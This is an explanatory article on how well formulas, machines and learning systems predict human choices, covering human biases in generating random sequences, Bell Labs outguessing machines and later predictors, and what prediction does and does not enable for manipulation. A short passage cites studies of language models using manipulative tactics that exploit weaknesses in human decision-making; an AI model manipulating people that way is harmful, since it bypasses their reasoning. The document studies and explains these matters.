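# How Well Learning Systems Predict Human Choices, and What That Enables for Manipulation

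## What does it mean to predict a choice?

Predicting a choice means stating in advance which option a person will take, or how likely they are to take each one. The predictor may be a psychologist with a theory, a formula fitted to old data or a large language model. Researchers have built machines to predict choices since the 1950s, at first to play guessing games against people and later to forecast which gamble someone will accept or what move they will make in an economic game. Someone who knows what another person is about to do can sometimes gain from it in a game, in a negotiation or when trying to change that person's mind. How much they gain depends partly on how good the prediction is, which is hard to judge from the percentage of correct predictions alone.

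### Accuracy and its baseline

Whether 55% accuracy is good depends on what is being predicted. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2016), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, say it would be a stunning success for predicting from past returns whether a stock will rise or fall, but mediocre for predicting from a student's background whether the student will enrol in college. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, add that it would be extremely poor for predicting the Earth's next movement from the masses and positions of the sun and planets.

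Part of the difference comes from the baseline, the accuracy anyone can reach without skill. When two options are equally common, the baseline is 50%. If nine people in ten take the same option, always guessing that option gives 90% accuracy, so a complex model with 88% accuracy does worse than this simple guess.

The model also has to be tested on choices that were not used to fit it, because a flexible enough model can memorise the data it learned from and then fail on anything new, which statisticians call overfitting. The usual remedy is to hold back part of the data, fit the model on the rest and score it only on the part held back. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes this method.

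### What a correct guess is worth

Matching pennies is a simple game in which a player can win money by predicting the opponent's choice. Two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. If the sides match, one player (the matcher) takes the other's coin. If they differ, the other player (the mismatcher) takes the matcher's coin. A matcher who expects heads therefore shows heads, while a mismatcher who expects heads shows tails.

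Call the probability of a correct guess p. The predictor wins one coin with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, so the average gain per round is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

On average, a predictor that guesses blindly (p = 0.5) earns nothing, and one that is always right earns a coin every round. A predictor with 55% accuracy earns an average of 0.10 coins a round, or ten coins in a hundred rounds. Over a hundred rounds, luck typically moves the total by about ten coins in either direction, so the 55% predictor loses coins overall about one time in seven. Over a thousand rounds, that happens less than one time in a thousand. A predictor with this small an edge therefore gains little from a single bet but can profit reliably by repeating it many times.

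The opponent can defend against prediction by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) explain why in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*. If the opponent shows tails more than half the time, the other player can profit on average by betting on tails, and the same holds for heads. The other player's expected gain is zero, whichever side they show, only if the opponent shows each side exactly half the time. Choosing among moves at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, the 50-50 mix on both sides is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

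Choosing heads and tails in the right proportions doesn't make a player unpredictable. A player who strictly alternates them shows each side half the time but loses every round to an opponent who notices. Pavlovic and colleagues give a subtler example: if the counting numbers are written in binary, one after another, every short pattern of 0s and 1s turns up in the long run as often as it would in fair coin flips, yet anyone who knows the rule can name the next digit. So a balanced record doesn't prove that a player is unpredictable, since it may contain a pattern that nobody has tested for yet.

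A player who randomises perfectly only breaks even on average, however weak or strong the opponent. To profit from a weak opponent, the player has to depart from 50-50, which gives a stronger opponent something to exploit. People also find it hard to keep randomising perfectly, and guessing machines have beaten them because of it.

### Thinking one step further

Equilibrium makes strong assumptions about how people think, especially in a game they have never seen before. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, survey experiments in which people's first moves often depart from equilibrium in regular ways. The model they favour is level-k reasoning, in which a player assumes that others think a certain number of steps ahead and thinks one step further. It starts from an imagined naive player, level 0, who usually picks at random.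 A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Most people seem to take between one and three steps.

One of the games that Fudenberg and colleagues analyse illustrates the steps. Two players each pick one of three moves. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the same table applies to the other.

| Own move | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Average |
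|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 60 | 63.3 |

A level-1 player thinks all three moves by the other side equally likely, goes by the average and picks move 3. A level-2 player expects move 3 and answers with move 1, for a payoff of 70. A level-3 player expects move 1, and the best answer to that is move 1 again, so every higher level plays it too and the game has reached an equilibrium at 40 each. (Both players would get 80 if both chose move 2, but none of the steps leads there.)

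People's wrong beliefs about each other follow regular patterns, which a predictor can use. Someone who knows that their opponent stops at level 1 can play move 1 and earn 70 instead of the 40 they would get at equilibrium.

### Forecasting a crowd and forecasting a person

Suppose that 65% of people offered two gambles pick gamble A. A model that has learned this can forecast the share who will pick A among the next thousand people to within about three percentage points 95% of the time. But without information about the individuals, the best it can do for each person is predict A, which is right 65% of the time. If it instead matched the observed split by predicting A for a random 65% of people and B for the rest, it would be right only 54.5% of the time.

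The same gap appears in the data that Fudenberg and colleagues use, 23,137 first moves in 486 games with three options each. An ideal predictor could name the most common move in every game without error. But in the 359 games where no option was worse than another whatever the opponent did, a predictor given each game's most common move still got about 41% of individual players' moves wrong. A claim that a model "predicts human behaviour" can refer to either task, and error rates on the two can differ this much on the same data.

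An average of 65% can also come from very different populations. If 65% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, a little knowledge about each person could push accuracy towards 100%. If every person instead picks A on 65% of occasions, knowing who is choosing adds nothing. A single round of choices looks the same in both cases, and only repeated observation of the same people can tell them apart. How much personal data can improve predictions depends largely on which case is closer to the truth for the choice in question.

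### The ceiling and the distance to it

The predictability ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach from the information it is given. In the gamble example, the ceiling is 65% for a predictor that sees only the gambles. The ceiling depends on both the choice and the information, so it can rise when the predictor is given new information about the person or the setting, but not when it only makes better use of the information it already had.

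To estimate the ceiling, Fudenberg and colleagues use a method so simple that it hardly counts as a model. They make a table with one row for each situation, write in each row what people most often did there (or, when the answer is a number, the average answer), and use the table to predict fresh choices. With enough observations per row, nothing that sees only the situation can beat the table. They then ask how much of the possible improvement a theory achieves, and call that share its completeness:

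completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

In the 359 games, random guessing among three moves is wrong 66% of the time. The model tested is a close relative of level-k reasoning, and in these games it always predicted the level-1 move. It is wrong 49% of the time, and the table is wrong 41% of the time. Completeness is therefore (0.66 − 0.49) / (0.66 − 0.41) = 0.17 / 0.25, or 68%. The model predicts barely half of all moves correctly, but it achieves about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that is possible from the payoffs alone. In games where the level-1 move is far more attractive than the alternatives, the model's completeness is 97%.

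In a second case from the same work, students in Zurich stated the sure sum they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The researchers measured error as the average squared distance between the predicted and the stated sum. Predicting a lottery's average payout gave an error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a formula that lets people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, reduced the error to 67.38, and the lowest achievable error was 65.58. The theory is thus 95% complete, and a better formula could reduce the error only slightly. The remaining error is large because different students priced the same lottery differently.

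When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the lowest achievable error on the other 45 was 55.45. Knowing five answers per person appears to lower the error more than any new theory of lotteries could, though the comparison is rough because this figure and the earlier one come from somewhat different people and lotteries.

A completeness score is only as reliable as the baseline and ceiling used to calculate it. A weaker baseline makes any theory look more complete. The table method needs many people facing exactly the same situation, which laboratories can arrange but ordinary life rarely supplies. Elsewhere, as Liang explains, researchers often use a powerful machine-learning program as a substitute for the best possible predictor. If a better predictor exists, the ceiling is too low and the completeness score is too high.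 Economists are still refining the measure. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) separates a score for the best-fitting version of a theory from a stricter one that penalises the theory for the full range of predictions it allows.

### Manipulation

Manipulation influences a person by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide instead of giving them reasons. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, uses nearly the same definition. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers facts and arguments the person can examine; from coercion, which forcibly narrows the options; and from nudging, which rearranges the setting in which someone chooses. They count deception as a special case of manipulation.

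Not everyone accepts such a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) roughly groups the rival accounts into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and notes that some philosophers doubt that anyone can define it. Most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though both are hard to miss, which counts against the popular view that manipulation is hidden influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes close to this view when it refers to influencing people without their full awareness or understanding.

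A definition based on exploiting weaknesses covers those open tactics, but it requires someone to decide what counts as a weakness. Some evidence suggests that patients agree to an operation more readily when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Both figures are true, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who chooses the survival rate for its effect is manipulating the patient.

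None of these definitions includes prediction. A swindler can manipulate people by reading them all the same script, without predicting what any of them will do. It is also possible to predict correctly what thousands of people will do without influencing any of them. Liang makes the general point with an example from economic development. A model may predict which countries will escape poverty without helping a government that wants its own country to escape, because the government needs to know the causes.

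In matching pennies, a system that predicts its opponent's move can win by adjusting its own move, without influencing the opponent's. To move someone from gamble A to gamble B, a system must predict what the person would do under a different offer or message, and a record of choices made under one offer may contain no information about that.

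## How random are the sequences people make up?

A player of matching pennies is safe from prediction only if their choices are random. Since the early 1950s, psychologists have tested people's ability to choose randomly by asking them to imitate coin flips or to call out digits as if drawing them from a hat. Nearly all of these experiments have found patterns, most commonly that people switch between heads and tails more often than a coin would.

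*Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (Wagenaar, 1972) reviews 15 experiments in which adults tried to produce a random series without feedback. Most found that people switched between options more often than a random series would. Only one experimenter, Ross, concluded that participants were good at the task. Ross's participants stamped an X or an O on each card, and Wagenaar suspected that some had grown bored and kept using the same stamp, which would have masked a tendency to switch.

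Wagenaar could combine little else from the 15 experiments because no two differed in just one respect. They offered 2 to 26 options, asked for 20 to 2,520 responses and used 2 to 124 people. Measurement is still a problem. In *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, Angelike and Musch (2024) describe a broad consensus that people's sequences contain patterns that make them predictable, but also many competing ways to measure those patterns.

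People make a similar mistake when they judge sequences that someone else produced. Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar (1991), in *The perception of randomness*, report that people see streaks in random series and expect shorter runs than chance produces. Most people imagine that a random series of coin flips has roughly balanced heads and tails in every short stretch, with no long runs or obvious patterns, but a real coin has no tendency to even out over a few flips.

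*Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) lists studies in which people made up two-option sequences or grids. On average, people switched from one option to the other 56% to 63% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. When people rated finished sequences instead, they usually judged those with about 60% switching to be the most random. In one experiment by Lisanby and Lockhead, people judged human-made strings to be random more often than they did truly random strings.

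### What a 60% switching habit gives away

If someone switches sides on 60% of flips and has no other pattern, an opponent who always guesses "switch" is right 60% of the time. In matching pennies, that opponent wins an average of 0.20 coins a round and only has to remember the last flip.

The habit also makes long runs rarer. After any flip, a fair coin shows the same side four more times in a row with probability 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. For the switcher, the probability is 0.4⁴ = 2.56%. About 46% of 20-flip sequences from a fair coin contain a run of five or more, compared with 24% of the switcher's.

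Even so, the switcher's sequence is close to random by one measure. Falk and Konold measure randomness by entropy, the amount of new information that each flip adds. A fair coin adds one bit per flip, and a player who switches 60% of the time adds 0.97 bits. That player can still lose a fifth of a coin per round to an opponent who has noticed the habit.

### How much of the pattern theories explain

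The sequences people make up contain patterns beyond a single switching rate. In a 2017 version of their work on completeness, Kleinberg and colleagues asked 638 people online to type strings of eight imaginary coin flips. Most typed 50 strings, with 30 seconds for each. The researchers told participants they would be paid only if a program could not confidently tell that a human had made the strings. After dropping anyone who repeated a string more than five times, they had 21,975 strings from 471 people.

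These participants switched on 52.7% of flips, much closer to chance than in the older studies. The payment rule may partly explain this, since Falk and Konold mention several experiments in which more motivating instructions made people's sequences more random. But each choice also depended on several earlier flips. The table shows how often heads followed four patterns, next to figures Kleinberg and colleagues quote from older work by Rapoport and Budescu.

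| Last three flips | Heads next, Kleinberg and colleagues | Heads next, Rapoport and Budescu |
|---|---|---|
| tails, tails, tails | 52% | 70% |
| heads, tails, tails | 54% | 62% |
| tails, heads, tails | 60% | 59% |
| heads, heads, tails | 45% | 49% |

In the older data, people tended to end streaks, choosing heads 70% of the time after three tails. The online participants hardly reacted to a streak of three, but once they started alternating, they tended to continue. After two heads and a tail, they were more likely to choose tails again, so an opponent who always guessed "switch" would have been wrong more often than right.

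Kleinberg and colleagues then compared two theories of how people misjudge chance. In the first, by the economist Matthew Rabin, people act as if they were drawing heads and tails from an urn without putting them back, so each head makes the next one less likely until the urn is refilled. In the second, by Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos, people act as if every past head lowers the chance of another, with an effect that fades over time. Kleinberg's team used each theory to predict the probability that the eighth flip of a string was heads, given the first seven. The error is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, so always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.25.

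The urn theory reduced the error to 0.2494 and the fading-memory theory to 0.2492. A table listing what people usually did after each of the 128 possible openings reduced it to 0.2439. The fading-memory theory is therefore only 13% complete and the urn theory 10%, compared with 95% for cumulative prospect theory on lottery prices.

An error of 0.2439 is still close to 0.25. A predictor that was 57.8% confident in every guess, and right that often, would have an error of 0.578 × 0.422 = 0.2439, so the table corresponds to predicting the eighth flip correctly about 58% of the time at best. This is roughly the best anyone could do after seeing seven flips and knowing nothing about the person who made them. A player who predicted this well would earn about 0.16 coins a round at matching pennies.

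Psychologists seem to have already identified most of the useful features. When Kleinberg and colleagues gave a standard machine-learning program the features earlier researchers had described, such as the number of heads, the share of switches and the lengths of runs, it achieved 93% of the table's improvement. Fudenberg and colleagues later found that the number of heads among the first seven flips alone achieved 59%, while the exact order of the last four flips achieved only 36%. This fits the idea that people keep a rough tally and try to balance it, although some of the effect could come from people who prefer one side.

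The patterns also carried over to other people and tasks. The table built from the original strings still did better than guessing when a new group imitated a coin with "r" on one side and "2" on the other, when people wrote 15 flips instead of eight, and when it was tested on sequences that the psychologists Nickerson and Butler had collected from students at Tufts University. Its error on the students' sequences was 0.2325, lower than on the data used to build it, because the students' sequences were less random.

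People who are not trying to be random can show the same habit. Baseball umpires, who decide whether a pitch is a strike or a ball, tend to avoid long runs of the same call. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the pitches themselves followed a pattern that could explain this, and found very little pattern in them. For the umpires' calls, the better theory was 21% complete.

### Why people switch too often

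One explanation is that people have a wrong idea of what randomness looks like and reproduce it faithfully. The judgement experiments support this, because people comparing finished sequences don't have to remember or produce anything, yet they still judge the ones with too much switching to be more random. Falk and Konold suggest this happens because people try to find a short description of a sequence and call it random when they fail. A long run is easy to describe, so it makes a sequence look less random. In three experiments, measures of how hard a sequence was to describe predicted people's ratings better than its actual randomness did.

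Others attribute the extra switching to limited memory. The psychologist Yaakov Kareev argued that people try to make their sequences typical, with the right balance of heads and tails, but can remember only the last few flips. Suppose someone fills in flips six at a time, putting three heads and three tails in random order in each set. Within a set, three of the other five flips differ from any given flip, so the chance of switching on the next flip is 3/5. Between sets, it is 50%, which makes the overall switching rate 58%. For sets of n flips, the rate is 50% plus 50%/n, which gives 62.5% for sets of four and 52.5% for sets of twenty. The measured range of 56% to 63% corresponds to sets of about four to eight flips. Real people are surely less regular than this, but balancing heads and tails over a short stretch is enough to produce the observed amount of switching.

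A different memory theory holds that people remember too much. Someone who immediately forgot each choice couldn't react to earlier ones, so distraction should make sequences more random. Wagenaar found this effect in later experiments that diverted people or loaded their memory, but two of the research teams in the 1972 review had found that a second task made sequences less random. Falk and Konold point out that both memory theories could be right, because human memory lies between a perfect memory, which would let people correct every imbalance, and no memory at all, which would leave them nothing to correct.

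The newest of these accounts connects made-up sequences to the noise in people's other decisions. In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to call out random heights of British adults, one every two seconds for five minutes. They did this once as if every height were equally common and once following the real distribution. Participants moved to a neighbouring height 22% of the time, compared with 7% when the researchers shuffled the same answers. They switched between rising and falling heights 47% of the time, compared with 65% in the shuffled versions.

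Castillo and colleagues explain this as local sampling, in which the mind finds each new item by taking a step from the last one and tends to keep going in the same direction. Statisticians use similar algorithms to explore complicated probability distributions. The main alternative was a schema model, in which people run through familiar routines, such as counting upwards, and change routine when the result starts to look orderly. Local sampling described 14 of the 20 participants best in the equal-heights task and 15 in the realistic one. Unlike the schema model, it could also explain how most people managed to call out middling heights more often when asked to follow the real distribution.

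But in a second experiment, where people memorised a row of seven syllables and then called them out at random, the schema model was the best model for 19 of 20 participants. This was mainly because people rarely said the same syllable twice in a row, while the local samplers repeated syllables too often. That is a serious weakness if the local sampling theory is to cover coin flips, which Castillo and colleagues did not test. With only two options, a sampler can't take small steps. It can only repeat or switch, and most people repeat too little. The researchers suggest that people might reject a sample that matches the last one. That would produce extra switching, but only by adding the missing bias as an assumption. For coin flips, short-range balancing together with a mistaken idea of randomness explains more of the evidence.

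### Individual habits and age

People differ widely from these averages. Falk and Konold note that a minority usually repeat too often instead of too rarely. Suppose that 80% of players switch 65% of the time and the other 20% switch only 40% of the time. An opponent who always guesses "switch" would be right 60% of the time. An opponent who knew which kind of player they faced could guess "repeat" against the second group, and would be right 64% of the time overall.

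That gain depends on whether people's habits are stable. The psychologist David Budescu found that individuals had consistent styles when producing random sequences. The evidence across different tasks is mixed. Falk found moderate correlations between the same person's responses, while Wiegersma found low ones or none. A record of someone's imaginary coin flips may therefore predict their next flips well but help little in predicting their behavior in a different task.

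The complexity of the sequences people make up also varies with age. Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues (2017) report in *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25* that it peaks in early adulthood. A complex sequence is, roughly, one that is hard to describe in a shorter form, so it has fewer patterns a predictor can use.

### When people do better

People's apparent failure to produce random sequences may come partly from the instructions. Nickerson argues that these are often ambiguous, because "random" can describe either how a sequence is produced or how it looks. A participant who thinks the experimenter wants a random-looking sequence has good reason to avoid six heads in a row. In *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation*, participants came closest to chance when they were told to choose irregularly or to imagine tossing a coin, which are instructions about how to produce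 the sequence rather than how it should look.

Teaching people about chance can make them overcorrect. In an experiment by Ross and Levy that Wagenaar reviewed, participants repeated choices too often at first, then switched too often after being told how often runs occur. Feedback on people's own sequences has worked better. Allen Neuringer reported in 1986 that people could learn to produce much more random sequences when they saw how their attempts scored on statistical tests. They might still have had habits that those tests did not measure, and few people get such feedback outside a laboratory.

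A more basic objection is that the supposed bias may be a reasonable conclusion from limited experience. In 20 flips of a fair coin, the patterns heads-heads-heads-heads and heads-heads-heads-tails each occur about once on average. But the first pattern tends to occur in clusters, since five heads in a row contain it twice, so it has a 48% chance of appearing at all, against 75% for the second. Someone who has seen only short stretches of flips may therefore correctly remember fewer stretches containing the first pattern than the second. *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* describes two experiments in which people watched a random source and then made up their own sequences. The sequences differed clearly from chance in how often each pattern occurred on average, but were remarkably close to it in whether a pattern appeared at all within a short window. This makes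 people look more sensible, but an opponent can still exploit how rarely they repeat a choice.

Competition seems to help more. In two studies by Rapoport and Budescu, people switched 58% to 59% of the time when told to produce a random sequence. In the later study, published in 1994, a group came closer to chance when playing a game in which one player's gain was the other's loss. Budescu and Rapoport thought the game kept players from dwelling on their earlier choices. Castillo and colleagues mention another possibility, that people try harder when competing. Either way, experiments in which people imitate a coin probably overstate how much an opponent could win from the same people in a real game.

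The direction of the bias can also change. Kleinberg and colleagues examined 29,864 sequences of rock-paper-scissors throws from a Facebook game, in which players changed their throw 64% of the time. Independent throws with the same overall frequencies would have changed about 66% of the time, so these players repeated themselves slightly too often. A program built to expect too much switching from every opponent would have started with a wrong assumption about them.

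## How do outguessing machines work, and how often do they win?

An outguessing machine predicts a person's next move in a repeated game and plays to beat it. In the early 1950s, two researchers at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, each built one out of relays, the electrical switches used in telephone exchanges. Both machines played matching pennies and won whenever they matched the person's choice of heads or tails. David Hagelbarger explained in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) that he built his because telephone companies serve large numbers of people whose needs change, and a computer that adjusts to changing surroundings might serve them well. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simplified version of it.

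### Hagelbarger's SEER

SEER's memory has eight compartments, one for each situation the machine can be in. Three facts determine the situation: whether the machine won or lost the play before last, whether it then repeated its side or switched, and whether it won or lost that last play. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules from Hagelbarger's paper.

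Each compartment holds a counter that starts at zero and can range from −3 to +3. After a play in that situation, the counter goes up by one if repeating would have won and down by one if switching would have won. The machine repeats when the count is positive and switches when it is negative. Because the count is limited to this range, old plays soon lose their influence.

The compartment also records whether the machine won its last two plays in that situation. If it won both, it follows the counter. If it won one, it follows the counter 75% of the time. If it lost both, it picks a side at random. So a player who works out what SEER will do can exploit this only briefly in each situation before the machine starts to randomise.

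*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%. A machine that chose at random would have won about 4,898, with a standard deviation of 49, so SEER finished about 6.5 standard deviations above chance, which luck can't plausibly explain. But its advantage was only 0.065 coins a round, or 641 coins in total.

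### Shannon's machine, play by play

Shannon's machine uses the same eight situations, seen from the person's side. For each situation, it stores only what the person did next the last two times. If the person did the same thing both times, the machine predicts that they will do it again. Otherwise it guesses at random, as it does at the start of a game, before it has found any patterns. Boing Boing quotes the 1953 memo in which Shannon described these rules.

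Suppose a player always repeats after a win and switches after a loss. The table shows the first twelve plays, with the machine's random guesses filled in so that half are right.

| Play | Situation | What the player did there before | Machine's guess | Player's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | | tails (random) | heads | player |
| 2 | none yet | | heads (random) | heads | machine |
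| 3 | won, repeated, lost | nothing yet | heads (random) | tails | player |
| 4 | lost, switched, won | nothing yet | tails (random) | tails | machine |
| 5 | won, repeated, lost | switched | tails (random) | heads | player |
| 6 | lost, switched, won | repeated | heads (random) | heads | machine |
| 7 | won, repeated, lost | switched, switched | tails | tails | machine |
| 8 | lost, switched, lost | nothing yet | tails (random) | heads | player |
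| 9 | lost, switched, won | repeated, repeated | heads | heads | machine |
| 10 | won, repeated, lost | switched, switched | tails | tails | machine |
| 11 | lost, switched, lost | switched | heads (random) | heads | machine |
| 12 | lost, switched, lost | switched, switched | tails | tails | machine |

The machine is right on four of its eight random guesses and on all four guesses that follow a pattern. If the player keeps to this habit, they will lose every later play, because each loss returns them to "lost, switched, lost", where the machine already predicts a switch. If they instead repeat their previous choice once, they win that play and the two stored responses no longer agree, so the machine goes back to guessing at random in that situation.

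Few people are this regular, but many people's moves depend partly on the last result. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), 36 of 90 people playing rock-paper-scissors showed a statistically significant link between the outcome of one round and their next move.

Against a weak habit, Shannon's rule does poorly. Take a player who switches 60% of the time in every situation, regardless of what they did before. The two stored responses are both "switched" 36% of the time, both "repeated" 16% of the time, and different the remaining 48%. The machine's accuracy is then

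0.36 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 52%.

Always guessing "switch" would be right 60% of the time. The machine often follows the wrong pattern or finds none, because two responses are too few to reveal a mild preference reliably. But using only two responses lets it adjust to a change in the player's habit by the time the same situation has come up twice more.

### How Shannon beat it

William Poundstone, who wrote a book about outguessing people, says Shannon was the only person tested who could beat the machine. In Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers*, he says Shannon ran the machine's rule in his head to work out its prediction, then did the opposite.

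A player who knows the machine's rule can win 75% of plays. When the two stored responses for a situation agree, the player can predict the machine's guess and win by doing the other thing. The stored responses then differ, so the machine guesses at random on the next visit to that situation, and the player wins half the time. If the player repeats their latest response on that visit, the stored responses agree again and the next win there is certain. Half of all plays are then sure wins and half are even chances, for an average gain of 0.50 coins a round. No strategy can do better in the long run, because every sure win makes the machine's next guess in that situation random. The player has to remember two responses for each of eight situations, which is hard to do at speed.

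Poundstone's claim probably means that nobody else could beat the machine consistently. If the machine won about as often as SEER, an ordinary player would finish ahead by luck in more than one in five games of 100 plays.

### The two machines play each other

Shannon's machine had about half as many relays as SEER, and people at Bell Laboratories argued over which was better. To settle it, they built a third machine as umpire and had the first two play each other several thousand times. Hagelbarger reported that Shannon's machine won by about 55 to 45.

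Breazu and colleagues reimplemented both machines in software and repeated the contest. Over ten games of 200 plays, Shannon's machine won 56.4% of plays, for an average score of 112.8 to 87.2. SEER was ahead in three of the ten games after 50 plays but in none after 100. The researchers attribute the slow start to empty memories, since neither machine can predict much until it has encountered each situation a few times.

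The counters probably explain why the smaller machine wins. When a counter stands at +3 and the opponent's behaviour reverses, SEER needs four plays in that situation before the counter points the other way, while Shannon's machine needs two. Adjusting quickly helps against SEER, whose instructions keep changing as its counters move. It may help less against people, who can keep a mild habit for a long time, so the contest doesn't show which machine would do better against them.

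### Longer memories

Relays were expensive, and both machines look back only two plays. A context predictor can look back much further. It finds earlier moments with the same recent history and predicts that the person will repeat the choice they made then.

Breazu and colleagues built a simple outguessing machine. Their program records each play as one of four symbols, according to whether the opponent repeated or switched and whether they won or lost. It finds each earlier occurrence of the latest symbol and counts what came next. It then does the same for the last two symbols, the last three and so on, until it finds at most one match. It predicts from the longest sequence whose counts favour one choice. If there is none, it guesses at random.

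In its counting, the program assumes that the opponent learns from results. It predicts that they will repeat a response that won and reverse one that lost, rather than simply do what they did before. Breazu's team suggest that a plain count of repeats and switches might work better against human opponents, but they had not tried it.

After 200 plays in each game, the context predictor beat SEER in all ten games, by an average of 112.6 to 87.4, and Shannon's machine in all ten, by an average of 113.7 to 86.3. It also usually beat the people it played, but Breazu and colleagues give no figures because the results varied too much from person to person.

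Memory is only useful if the same history comes up again. With four symbols, there are 64 possible histories of three plays and 256 of four, and 256 is more than the number of plays in the game. In the ten games against Shannon's machine, the program most often used a history of three plays, and it used a history of five in only 12 of 2,000 predictions.

The computer scientist Bailey put a version of Shannon's machine online. It predicts whether a visitor will press the left or the right side of a window, and Bailey warns that it is quite difficult to hold its accuracy below 50%. Another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, wrote a program for a Berkeley class to predict whether people trying to type at random would press f or d next. He reports in *Quantum Computing since Democritus* (2013) that even a crude model based on their earlier key presses was right about 70% of the time. He says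 he could not beat it himself, although he knew how it worked, but one student held it to 50%.

A program that predicted 70% of choices correctly would win 0.40 coins a round, about six times as much as SEER did. But Aaronson's figure comes from people pressing keys in quick succession, who have little time to think about what the program will predict. Players' choices also seem to be less regular when they compete, so the figure probably overstates how well a program would do in a game for money.

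### Guessing how a player thinks

Tian and colleagues built their program around level-k reasoning, in which each player thinks one step further than they expect the other to. In their version of the game, the program hides a treasure on the left or the right, and the person, who plays the matcher, searches for it.

A level-0 person assumes that the program will choose the same side as last time, and copies that side. A level-1 person assumes that the program will avoid the person's last choice, and so switches sides. A level-2 person picks the side the program did not choose last time, and a level-3 person repeats their own last choice. Level 4 leads to the same choice as level 0, so only four levels are distinct.

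With only two sides, several levels lead to the same move. After a win, levels 0 and 3 repeat and levels 1 and 2 switch. After a loss, levels 0 and 1 switch and levels 2 and 3 repeat. The program therefore only has to estimate which pair of levels the person is in, and how likely they are to stay in it after a win or a loss. It allows five possible values for each of four such probabilities, which with the four levels makes 2,500 combinations.

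The program uses Bayesian updating to assign each of these combinations a probability. After every move, it raises the probability of the combinations that predicted the move and lowers the rest. In the model, people make the choice their level implies 95% of the time. One observed move therefore multiplies the odds between two pairs of levels by 20, so if the two were equally likely before the move, one now has a 95% probability.

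The person may still change level before the next round. Suppose the program is 95% sure that the person was at level 0 or 3. It estimates that players at those levels stay at one of them after a win 70% of the time, and that players at the other two levels move to one of them half the time. The chance that the person is now at level 0 or 3 is then 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 69%. Allowing for slips, the chance that they repeat is about 67%.

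If a player repeats 67% of the time, always betting on "repeat" would be right 67% of the time. Tian and colleagues' program bets on "repeat" only 67% of the time, which lowers its accuracy to 56%. They chose this to make the program harder to figure out, so its win rate is lower than its predictions would allow.

Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose sides at random. They played the two programs in random order and didn't know that they differed. The predicting program beat 27 of the 30 volunteers, and its average winnings kept growing throughout, while the random program's average winnings stayed close to zero.

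The 90% figure for Tian's program is the share of players it beat, while SEER's 53.3% is the share of rounds it won, so the two can't be compared directly. A program that won 55.5% of rounds against every player would be ahead of about 90% of them after 150 rounds, and one that won 53.3%, as SEER did, would be ahead of about 75%. Tian's program may well be better than SEER, but nobody in this experiment played both.

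Tian and colleagues also ran the program against simulated players who followed its model exactly, and it beat them only slightly faster than it beat real people. They take this as indirect evidence that the model captures something important about human decisions. But it does not show that people were reasoning in levels, because the levels come down to repeating or switching after a win or a loss. A player with simple habits and no theory about the opponent could make the same choices.

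### Combining predictors

An outguessing machine can use several prediction rules at once. Satat and Raskar's *The Mind Reader Game* describes an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that combines several predictors, some taken from Shannon and Hagelbarger, into a single guess. The player has three seconds a turn, and the first side to win 25 rounds wins the game. A program that is right 55% of the time would win about three such games in four.

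One method from the theory of combining predictors has a guarantee that holds against any opponent. A machine using it starts with N rules, each with a weight of 1. Before every round, the machine picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and makes the guess that rule recommends. After the round, it multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small number fixed in advance.

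Let M be the number of mistakes the best single rule makes over T rounds, and let E be the expected number the combination makes.

- At the end, the total weight is at least the weight of the best rule, which is e^(−ηM).
- If a share q of the weight is on rules that turn out wrong, the combination errs with probability q in that round, and the logarithm of the total weight falls by at least ηq − η²/8. (This follows from a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma.)

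The total weight starts at N, so adding up all the rounds gives

−ηM ≤ ln N − ηE + η²T/8,

which rearranges to

E − M ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the result is

E − M ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

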